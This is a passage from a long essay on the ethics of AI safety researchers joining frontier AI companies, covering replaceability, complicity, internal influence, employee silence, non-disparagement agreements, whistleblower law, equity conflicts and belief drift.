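The argument is easier to accept for jobs in sales than for jobs whose whole purpose is safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) applies it to technical safety researchers. He thinks they should expect to do harm by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and he gives four reasons.

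He doubts that the researchers can catch up. They are looking for general methods of containing AI systems while other engineers at the same company make those systems more complex and connect them to more of the outside world.

He also thinks safety research helps the rest of the company. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to turn into products, and a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it.

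Competition can change what a job is for. Remmelt points out that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research with more commercial use, that OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft, and that Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers under competitive pressure can tell a safety researcher to work on something else, who then has to comply or lose her job. His evidence for this is thin. He had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing Gemini for launch, and he said he couldn't confirm it.

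Remmelt's fourth reason is "safety-washing". A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. This is awkward for a good safety researcher, because the more impressive her work is, the more serious about safety the company looks.

Other critics of the frontier companies argue that safety researchers can do harm even without working on capabilities. They say most safety research at these companies either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to keep building larger models, while the hardest alignment problems remain unsolved.

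### Whether the company does net harm

Judging whether a company does more harm than good means comparing the world with one in which the company doesn't exist. Joe Carlsmith tried this before he joined Anthropic, and felt worse about the AI industry without Anthropic than with it. He noted that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Nobody knows what that would be. If most of them would be testing models for governments and nonprofits, the world without Anthropic looks fairly good, but if they would be at OpenAI, it looks much like the present one with a competitor missing.

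Carlsmith's favourable view of Anthropic depended on work that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as studying alignment in the strongest models, publishing evidence of worrying behaviour and supporting the right regulation. He was wary of arguments for the company that relied on its doing this work at great commercial cost. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, which makes his caution look sensible.

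A company's overall record can also mislead someone deciding whether to join now. Suppose that founding the company did 100 units of irreversible harm by speeding up the AI race, and that its present work does 40 units of good. The total is −60, but a new employee strengthens only the present work. Conversely, a company with a good record may be about to start something dangerous. A job-seeker needs to estimate what the company would do from now on with an extra employee's help.

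A candidate may not need to know precisely how responsible a company is before taking a job such as protecting its models from theft, which 80,000 Hours guesses is useful regardless.

### What one employee adds

Carlsmith accepted that, as a first approximation, someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm, because they strengthen whatever it is already doing. But he argued that a particular job can do enough good to outweigh the harm of helping the institution. He could therefore think it right for someone to work on safety at a company even if the company did net harm.

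A simple formula shows what this reply requires. Let $V$ be the value of everything the company will do, $s$ the employee's share in strengthening it, and $d$ the effect of her own job apart from that. Then

$$\text{total effect} = sV + d.$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the company's value is −100, and a safety researcher's share is 0.001, about what an average employee would have in a company of 1,000 people. Her help to the company does 0.1 units of harm. If her research does 0.3 units of good, her total is +0.2, so her job does good overall even though the company does harm. Someone in a publicity job with a share of 0.002 and no separate effect has a total of −0.2.

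Most of Remmelt's objections amount to doubts about particular numbers in this calculation.

| Case | Share | Own effect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher, as above | 0.001 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Her research comes too late to be any use | 0.001 | 0 | −0.1 |
| After one year of three, the company moves her to product work | 0.001 | +0.1 | 0 |
| The company uses her research to win over recruits and politicians | 0.003 | +0.3 | 0 |
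| Publicity job | 0.002 | 0 | −0.2 |

The claim that every employee adds to the harm is therefore false as a general rule, but one of Remmelt's problems is enough to cancel the good in this example. The share is the hardest number to estimate, and a small error in it changes the result a lot because it multiplies something so large. A candidate can at least identify which number her decision depends on. If she is relying on her research being useful, she can ask the team which of its results changed how the company trained or released a model.

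It is less clear what to make of the objection that safety research also improves the product. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work. The aim of safety research is to get models to do what people want, and that is bound to be commercially useful. He thinks critics should ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. (He makes an exception for testing models for danger, which helps in a different way.)

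Nanda's interviewer objected that if the work makes a better product, the company has a reason to pay for it anyway, so a safety-minded researcher adds little. Nanda answered that companies fix problems once they become pressing, but in a hurry and usually by the standard method of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He expects that method to fail for problems such as deception. Someone who starts early can have a better method ready when the company wants one.

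This is a good answer for work on problems that the company isn't yet worried about. It is weaker for a researcher who makes today's chatbot more reliable, since plenty of people who don't share her concerns are paid to do that. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further and argues that technical progress in safety sometimes makes humanity less safe. This could happen if a partial fix led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Whether a technique does good then depends on who has it and what they do with it, so the candidate's doubts about the company still matter.

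### Replaceability

If one person turns down a harmful job, someone else might take it. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, set out the best-known version of this argument. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013), a graduate called Sophie could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. But the charity has many good applicants, and the next one would save nine, so Sophie saves one additional life a week by taking the job.

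MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she refuses, another engineer will take the job and the company will emit as much carbon dioxide. Since she cares about the climate, she might even find ways to reduce the company's emissions. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the people most at risk from climate change would want her to take it if they understood the situation.

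He recognises that many harmful jobs aren't like this. A different financial trader makes different trades and so harms different people, some of whom would otherwise have been fine. Taking such a job needs a stronger defence, though it might still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. A catastrophe from AI would be closer to climate change in this respect, because it would threaten everybody no matter which engineer had helped to build the system.

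MacAskill's real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation has to explain why people rightly admire what Schindler did. The example shows that such work is not always wrong. But Schindler knew whom he was saving, whereas a safety researcher can only hope that her work will matter. An engineer who deliberately worked inefficiently at an AI company would also be deceiving colleagues in what is much less clearly an emergency.

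80,000 Hours used to rely on replaceability in its advice, partly to defend taking jobs that might be harmful. In its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, it apologised for oversimplifying the argument. The article accepts that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but says nobody knows how much smaller. The employer might not find anyone else at that salary, and its second choice may be a good deal worse than the person it hired. Even if the true impact is half of what it seems, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

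Numbers make this clearer. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the company would fill the post with someone who would do the same work 80% as well. What the candidate changes by accepting is then

$$1 - 0.8q$$

of what she appears to do. If the company is certain to find a replacement, that is 20%. If the chance is even, it is 60%. Applied to the publicity job above, it turns −0.2 into −0.04 or −0.12. The harm shrinks but it is still harm, and it shrinks in the same proportion as the good that a safety researcher would do. Someone who uses replaceability to excuse a harmful job can't then claim full credit for a useful one.

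The fact that someone else would otherwise do a harmful job can make it a good job to take only if that person would do the work differently, and not just less well. A publicity officer who refuses to exaggerate what a model can do may be better for the world than the enthusiast who would otherwise write the press releases, but she would have to be fairly sure she could keep refusing. If the job itself does harm, being good at it also counts against her, since the company chose her because it expected her to do it better than anyone else. 80,000 Hours makes this point about AI companies, and adds that their high salaries and fast hiring suggest they are short of talented people. If so, each additional recruit increases how much work gets done.

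Each person who takes a job displaces someone, who goes elsewhere and displaces someone else. Todd's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls this the "iteration effect". Because of it, comparing the candidate with her immediate replacement gives the wrong answer. AI safety is a small field, and the runner-up for a post on a company's safety team may well have an offer from METR. If the candidate would also go to METR after turning the company down, her decision only determines which of them works where. She should then ask which of them is better suited to working inside a company she distrusts. If the runner-up would leave the field without the company job, the candidate's decision also changes how many people work on safety.

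Replaceability looks different when many people face the same choice. A commenter on Remmelt's post argued that if safety-minded people turn down jobs at AI companies, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the safety-washing will continue anyway. Someone else had asked Remmelt why it would be worse for effective altruists to fill these jobs than for other people to fill them. He answered that treating the choice as one person's decision could be limiting. He said that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at these companies and explained why, a community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. He would rather the companies had to hire less talented people.

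A boycott works by making people harder to replace. If one safety researcher refuses a job, the company can offer it to the next, but if the best hundred refuse together, the company has a worse safety team and perhaps a worse reputation with the engineers it wants for other work. The boycott would probably weaken the safety team more than the teams that build larger models, which recruit from a much bigger pool of people. Nobody has tried a boycott large enough to show whether the damage to the company's reputation would be worth weakening its safety team. In a reply under the post, 80,000 Hours disagreed with Remmelt and said it thought a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

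People who apply any of these arguments to themselves should expect to be biased. According to a critical post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a person can feel wholly responsible for the good she does but less responsible for the harm, because she shares that responsibility with many others. In the formula, she would overestimate her own effect and underestimate her share. The post quotes a man who claims to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He said that to undo the damage, the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give more to charity than they had ever made.

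### Influence from inside

Some candidates hope to do good mainly by changing what the company does, rather than through their own research. In the formula this is part of the job's own effect, and it can be large because it acts on the company's whole value. Suppose a decision would remove a tenth of the harm in the example, or ten units. An employee would need a 1% chance of bringing it about to make up for the 0.1 units of harm she does by strengthening the company. A trusted adviser to the chief executive may have that chance, but a new engineer who only hopes that people will listen to her probably doesn't.

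Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that a safety team would have little to influence. He had reasoned that somebody would already be installing any safeguard that made money, and that nobody would allow one that lost money. But decisions in a large company are spread among many busy people, and hardly anyone has the job of looking for useful things that nobody is doing. Many safeguards would meet no objection within the company, and some would be welcome, but they will happen very late or not at all unless a safety team does the work.

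He described two ways of getting them adopted. One is to become a technical adviser whom the decision-makers trust. That requires a reputation for good judgement, which a person quickly loses by calling everything dangerous. He wants DeepMind's safety team to dismiss scaremongering so that people listen when it reports something worrying. The other way is to support the few senior people who already have this influence, and he thinks most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind do this. They show that a technique works, reduce the resources it needs, or write the code. A manager finds it much easier to accept finished code than to assign an engineer to implement an idea.

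Whether a safeguard gets used depends on practical details. Nanda said that the people responsible for a model want to know whether the method solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to fit into the existing system. A filter that catches every request for help with a cyberattack is useless to them if it also blocks many ordinary users. Academic papers often don't report these details. Someone inside the organisation knows which tests to run, which gives them an advantage over an equally able outsider.

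Company policies can help too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the early warning for cyberattacks in DeepMind's safety framework, people at the company became much more interested in developing the protections the framework would call for next. Nanda calls this a managed crisis because it creates some of the urgency of an accident without the accident. This works only as long as the company keeps the policy.

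Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was more pessimistic. According to Nanda's interviewer, she thought that many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence important decisions, but that this takes a specialised skill. Somebody has to talk to everyone involved and build agreement, and a researcher spends most of the day on research. Nanda thought there was some truth in this. He said that joining a frontier company out of concern for safety, without any plan, was probably better than nothing, but that people could do much better. 80,000 Hours thinks that employees can act as part of a company's conscience, especially at a small company, but that the hope of changing its culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there.

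It isn't obvious whether someone who wants to have influence should join a careful company or a careless one. A careless company has more to improve and fewer people trying to improve it, but a careful one is more likely to listen. Nanda doubts that most people would achieve much at a careless company, but still wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders think.

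Some researchers argue that staff who worry about safety matter most at a company that has only a handful of them, because they can install easy safeguards that no one else would bother with. People with experience inside such companies have replied that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder, and that a small group without much support would get little computing power and often wouldn't know what the rest of the company was doing. The disagreement is partly about who the staff would be, since ten people chosen for their skill at getting things done might succeed where ten typical safety researchers would fail.

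Someone worried about safety could also seek influence from outside the safety team. A commenter on Remmelt's post argued that colleagues can easily dismiss warnings from someone whose job is safety, but will take an ordinary engineer more seriously. He also thought that an organisation's members tend to converge on shared beliefs, so every worried person shifts what the organisation believes. Both points are plausible, but one worried engineer among fifty who aren't worried is more likely to adopt her colleagues' views than to change them, and in the meantime she is making the models more capable.

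### Objections that don't depend on results

Some people think the candidate could have a reason to refuse the job even if taking it would make things better. 80,000 Hours' article on replaceability gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. The victim will die in any case, but it is still wrong for someone else to shoot the victim first.

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) gave a case closer to a job offer, which MacAskill discusses at length. A factory that makes chemical weapons offers a job to George, who is morally opposed to such weapons. If he turns it down, someone else will do the work with far more zeal, and the factory will produce more weapons. If only results mattered, George should take the job. Williams argued that he still has a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest moral commitments. Williams uses "integrity"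 to mean acting on those commitments.

Williams thought that results mattered. In another of his cases, a man called Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would otherwise die with them, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should. But he objected that a theory based only on results makes such a choice look easy and can't explain why Jim should feel torn.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but thinks that many people who feel like George are in a different position. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have misunderstood their commitment. For example, a climate campaigner may feel disgust at the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so usually damage the environment. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, her concern for the climate is a reason to take it. MacAskill gives the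 example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

Engels had an advantage over most safety researchers because his employer couldn't control how he used his earnings. A researcher's discoveries belong to her company, which can use them to make a safer model or just a more profitable one. Engels's job also did little to strengthen capitalism as a whole, while a good researcher may noticeably strengthen a company with a few thousand employees.

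A candidate can tell which kind of objection she has by imagining being certain that her work would make a catastrophe less likely. If she would then be happy to join, her objection is about results, and the estimates earlier in this section address it. If she would still feel that she shouldn't join, perhaps because she thinks no company has the right to gamble with everybody's lives, she is in George's position, and a better estimate of her impact won't remove her objection. She may still decide that the objection matters less than the good she could do.

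Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that working at a harmful institution might be impermissible even if it has good results. His answer relied mainly on his sense that certain people he knew were right to work on safety at AI companies. Intuitions about particular cases are respectable evidence in ethics, but he knew these people and was about to do the same thing himself.

Employees also differ in how much they take part in what the company does. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity comes in degrees, and that a person's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much she contributes to it, how far she is responsible for her contribution, and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. A researcher who trains the largest models contributes a great deal and usually wants them to succeed. Someone who protects the models from thieves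 contributes less and may regret that they exist. A cleaner contributes very little. This account explains the common feeling that the researcher is more to blame than the cleaner, while the simple argument against joining can't. But it doesn't set a level of complicity at which a job becomes unacceptable, so people who agree on the ranking may still disagree about which jobs are acceptable.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers, among other cases, someone who joins a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology so that she can raise the alarm if something goes wrong. According to an online summary that credits the article to MacAskill (2017), it concludes that taking a career which directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm. It allows for exceptions and accepts that every career does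 some harm. The article is much more cautious than MacAskill's paper on replaceability, which argued that it is often better to earn money for charity in a controversial career than in an innocent but lower-paid one.

A rule like this is useful because people who calculate their own impact tend to err in their own favour. It applies clearly to someone who wants to sell AI models and give away the money. It is harder to apply to a safety researcher, since people disagree about whether her work directly causes harm.

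### What eleven specialists advised

80,000 Hours also asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, all by mid-2023, and its *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. The answers would probably have been more favourable if the question had been about safety roles.

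Three of the eleven were strongly opposed. One wrote that capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and that this outweighs any influence a person might gain over colleagues. He allowed one exception, for research that alignment really needs and that a careful team keeps strictly private. Another called it unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or make AI look like a profitable business to enter, but he advised people to find a company that keeps its research secret and doesn't push the frontier, rather than avoid AI jobs altogether. The third thought that a few very talented people account for much of the field's progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by speeding up alignment and by not speeding up capabilities.

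Three others were fairly positive. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that number by a six-thousandth, while a safety-minded researcher who became prominent could have a much larger effect on the field's habits and priorities. Another thought that effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities, and that an engineer could easily do enough good in other ways to make up for it. The third thought that distrust between the leading companies was the greatest danger. He would accept capabilities work by someone who made one company 1% less likely to expect betrayal by another, but thought that 0.1% might be too little. He advised people who couldn't judge whether they had this effect to stay out of capabilities research.

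The opponent who thinks that a few people drive progress and the supporter who counts conference authors disagree about how much one person contributes to it. Both could be right, because an average engineer may barely speed up the field while an exceptional one speeds it up a great deal, and frontier companies most want to hire exceptional people.

The remaining answers had more caveats. One person advised scepticism by default. Another thought some alignment research was so closely tied to capabilities that any solution that avoided the overlap would be incomplete. A third wanted people to avoid work that removes an obstacle to very powerful AI, such as making large models cheaper to train, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or they were careful about how they used and published it. He was relaxed about student projects, most of which affect only what the student learns.

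The last two disagreed about seniority. One recommended junior technical jobs, because what a beginner learns is probably worth more than the harm she does, but warned against some senior jobs, such as raising money for a company or publicising its achievements. The other thought that someone who wanted to push a company towards safety should take a capabilities job only if it was very senior, because a junior employee wouldn't have enough influence. He would recommend junior jobs for learning, if the person kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the risks. A senior employee contributes more to the company's success and has more power to change its direction, so a promotion can increase the good or the harm that a job does.

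## What disagreement costs an employee who stays

A person may do a lot of good at a company whose strategy she rejects and still find it hard to work there. She may get exhausted, or have to watch what she says. Her pay and her colleagues may also change what she believes without her noticing, which would also harm the people who rely on her judgement.

### Strain and lost effort

In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term "moral distress" for what a nurse feels when she believes she knows the right thing to do but the hospital makes doing it nearly impossible. She might, for example, have to keep giving painful treatment that she thinks is useless. Jameton distinguished this from being unsure what is right. A safety researcher who is certain that a model is too dangerous to release, but has to help prepare the release, is in the nurse's position. One who thinks the company is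 probably wrong but might be right is closer to being unsure.

People who disagree with an organisation often hide it. In 2003, Patricia Hewlin, who studies behaviour at work, coined the term "facades of conformity" for pretending to share an organisation's values. *Antecedents of facades of conformity* (Perrigino and Jenkins, 2022) summarises research that links this pretence to psychological strain, job stress, and lower satisfaction and engagement.

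Hewlin (2009), in *Wearing the cloak*, surveyed 238 employees in several industries. Employees who pretended to agree more often tended to have little say at work, to belong to a minority there, and to adjust their behaviour to their audience in general. They also tended to want to leave, and emotional exhaustion helped explain this link. *The effects of facades of conformity on employee voice and job satisfaction*, a study of 401 pairs of employees and employers in Taiwan, also links pretending, through exhaustion, to lower satisfaction and less willingness to speak up. Exhaustion could also be partly a cause of the pretending, since tired people may lack the energy to argue.

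In *To thine own self be true?*, Burnett, Dumas and Hewlin ran an experiment with undergraduates whose values supposedly differed from those of their discussion group and the university's administrators. The students feigned agreement more when they thought the group's leader had high integrity. A student discussion group is very different from a job, but if the same is true of AI companies, a dissenter could find it harder to be open with leaders who seem sincere about safety than with leaders she considers cynical.

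Good relations with a manager seem to reduce the pressure to pretend. *Limiting facades of conformity and its impact* reports a survey of 155 doctoral students and a study that followed 286 working adults over time. In both, people pretended less when they felt supported by the organisation and got on well with their manager or supervisor. A dissenter usually has more choice about her manager than about the company's strategy, so the manager is worth asking about before she joins a team.

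All this research is about values. Someone who shares a company's fears about AI and disagrees only with its plan has less to hide. Joe Carlsmith had even less to hide, because he published his objections to Anthropic before his first day there.

However, openness about disagreement probably doesn't restore lost effort, because being allowed to say that one's work does harm doesn't make it more satisfying. Nobody asked the students in Carpenter and Gong's experiment to pretend that they liked their campaign, and those working for the side they opposed still did much less.

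### Silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. At some point, 34 of them had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said clearly that they weren't. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. They could mostly discuss particular tasks and projects but not wider concerns about the organisation, which would include a disagreement about its strategy.

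People most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by disagreement with company policies and decisions (22.5%) and ethical or fairness issues (20%). Most gave several reasons for not speaking up.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
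| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

The ranking isn't reliable, because the number of interviewees who feared a label differs by only three from the number who feared punishment. The interviewees had also volunteered after hearing what the study was about, so the study may have attracted people who had relevant experiences to report. Still, the general finding is believable. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

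Milliken and her co-authors suggest why employees are so afraid of being labelled troublemakers. Colleagues hear even a labelled employee's innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble, so they trust her less and leave her out of discussions. Then she can't get the information and cooperation she needs, her work gets worse, and her opinions count for even less. They acknowledge that this part of the paper is speculative, but if it is right, a company's promise not to punish dissent would leave most of the fear in place. At an AI company, the label might be "doomer", and a researcher who needs other teams' computing power and code has a lot to lose from it.

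Employees also learn from their colleagues to keep quiet. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had never tried to speak up but had seen what happened to somebody who did. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this affects everyone still at the company. They are campaigning for a stronger law, but their point holds even if OpenAI's account is true, because her colleagues can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation.

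If everyone with a doubt keeps it private, each of them may think she is the only one, so finding even one ally is valuable. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room had done so. They did this only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. According to NYU Stern, a later experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues found that people keep quiet largely because they feel they have little power. A junior employee in that position can ask a senior person who shares her concern to raise it.

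### What she may say in public

Almost every employer expects staff to keep trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement is more restrictive, because it forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement of this kind. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, reported that it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that it existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million by refusing.

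Sam Altman apologised. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that documents leaked to Vox bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also dropped the clause for people leaving in future.

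Such a clause also affects people who stay. The longer someone works for the company, the more shares she earns and the more she could lose by criticising it later. If she doesn't see the exit agreement until she resigns, she can't take this into account when deciding whether to join. A candidate can ask to read the agreement before accepting the job, even at Anthropic, whose policy now forbids clauses against raising safety concerns.

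Ordinary confidentiality agreements can also keep criticism vague. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they made few specific charges, and suggested that the agreements they had signed to get their jobs might be why. An outsider can't tell whether critics are vague because of such agreements or because they have little to report.

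American law has been little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and Sayidali and her co-authors point out that the dangers the 13 feared weren't illegal. California's SB 53 now protects some staff of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who hears about a danger may therefore have no protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group the law covers.

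A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to get it through the Senate quickly in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

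Even if the bill passes, it won't cover most disagreement about strategy. A researcher who thinks her company should leave the AI race may have no security weakness or specific danger to report. She disagrees with a plan the company has announced, and whether she can publish her criticism depends on what she has agreed with her employer.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith spent some time agreeing with the company what he could write publicly. He needs its approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as the specification for Claude's behaviour. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He still expected informal pressure, confidential information and a lack of time to make public writing somewhat harder,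 and he thought readers would scrutinise his views differently once he worked for an AI company. He said that if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

These are generous terms, and Carlsmith was a well-known writer whom Anthropic wanted to hire. A graduate in her first job may not get them, but she can ask for a written answer about what she may publish. The restriction on writing about one's own work also covers the subject where an insider has the most to add.

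### Money

Frontier AI companies pay partly in shares, which gives an employee a reason to stay and to want the company to succeed. Suppose a new researcher receives shares worth $800,000 that become hers in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $600,000, or $1.8 million if the share price has tripled. The price rises when the company is doing well, which may be when she thinks it is doing the most harm. 80,000 Hours says that some people stay longer than they think they should because of their shares, and that a remaining financial stake can worry later employers who need to be independent, such as governments and outside evaluators.

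A reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith was going to help decide how Claude should behave, and the reader thought someone in that job should not stand to lose a huge sum if he concludes that further training or deployment is unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that his shares barely affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice the shares influencing him. He had thought about irrevocably committing them to charity, mainly so that other people could see that at least one employee didn't have this bias. He thought that his friends at work, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know all affected his judgement much more than the shares did.

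Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders needn't take his word for it, but he remained confident that he wasn't biased.

One question is whether money changes what an employee is willing to do. Suppose a six-month delay would lower the value of the company by 5%. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000. If her objection has one chance in a thousand of causing the delay, objecting costs her $100 on average, which is hardly enough to stop anyone. For a trusted adviser with the same shares and one chance in four, it costs $25,000 on average. For an executive who has $200 million in shares and makes the decision herself, it costs $10 million. Carlsmith makes the same point about leaders, who have both the most equity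 and the most influence. If the employee is one voice among many, he may well be right that money doesn't change what he is willing to do.

Money may also change what an employee believes, however much influence she has. Anyone with shares in a company would like to think it is safe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a real lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge had awarded. One student in each pair represented the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The plaintiffs predicted much higher awards, although accurate predictions earned a bonus. The gap was less than half as large when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. The students presumably didn't notice their bias. This supports the doubters, and it is also a reason to study a company's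 record before it makes an offer.

Carlsmith agreed with the reader that the conflict was real and said that refusing the equity would remove much of it, though a salary can also make people reluctant to annoy their employer. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, his family and being free to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now, reconsider as he learned more about his role, and arrange his spending so that he could comfortably afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value.

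Some employees reduce the conflict by promising their shares to charity. One had legally bound himself to give away half of his, the most that Anthropic would match. This removes much of the personal gain, but a donor who cares about the charities still wants the shares to rise in value. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove more of the conflict. Carlsmith noted that unless the company raised their cash pay to compensate, safety jobs would become less attractive compared with capabilities jobs, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money.

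A commenter suggested that equity may help a dissenter, because colleagues may listen more to someone who can say that a delay would be bad for her shares as well as theirs. He didn't expect this to work with the public, who can't easily tell what is in a company's interest and often assume that warnings about AI are advertising.

### Changes of belief

Belief drift is a change of view caused by surroundings or incentives rather than better arguments. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at frontier companies for this reason. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it thinks someone who joins a company she considers too relaxed about those risks may become more relaxed herself.

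Drift is hard to distinguish from learning, because a thoughtful person should change her mind when she sees new evidence. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of views, but refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions. He thought he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

Probability theory gives a partial test. Let $H$ be the claim that a company's strategy does harm, and $E$ whatever evidence a new employee will see in her first year. If she only learns from evidence, her possible future beliefs have to average out to her present one:

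$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid E)] = P(H).$$

If she now puts the chance of harm at 40%, she might think her estimate is equally likely to be 20% or 60% at the end of the year. But she can't reasonably expect it to fall to 20%, because then it should already be 20%.

Suppose she finds out that most people with her views who joined the company became less worried. She can't tell why from that alone. They may have learned something reassuring that outsiders don't know, in which case she should be less worried now. Or their surroundings may have worn them down, in which case she should expect to become less worried too, and discount the change when it happens.

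It would help to know which of an employee's beliefs changed. Staff learn much more about the models than about whether governments could agree to slow down. If she has become more optimistic about the models and no less hopeful about a slowdown, she has probably learned something. If she has also come to think a slowdown is impossible, the belief that best justifies her job, she should ask what she read or saw that persuaded her. She can also try the argument on a friend outside the company.

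80,000 Hours advises people at frontier companies to stay in close contact with others who worry about AI, and to avoid talking only to people who earn a living from the company's success. It suggests that a researcher might spend some of her working time with an outside safety group.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post repeated an argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts judgement more than equity does. He thought this might be true but, unlike the Anthropic employee, concluded that people should turn down the equity and also make a definite plan for handling the social pressure. He added that pessimists face this pressure too. Someone who spends every day at a campaign group with people who expect a catastrophe has fewer financial reasons to agree with them, but just as many social ones.

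### What outsiders infer

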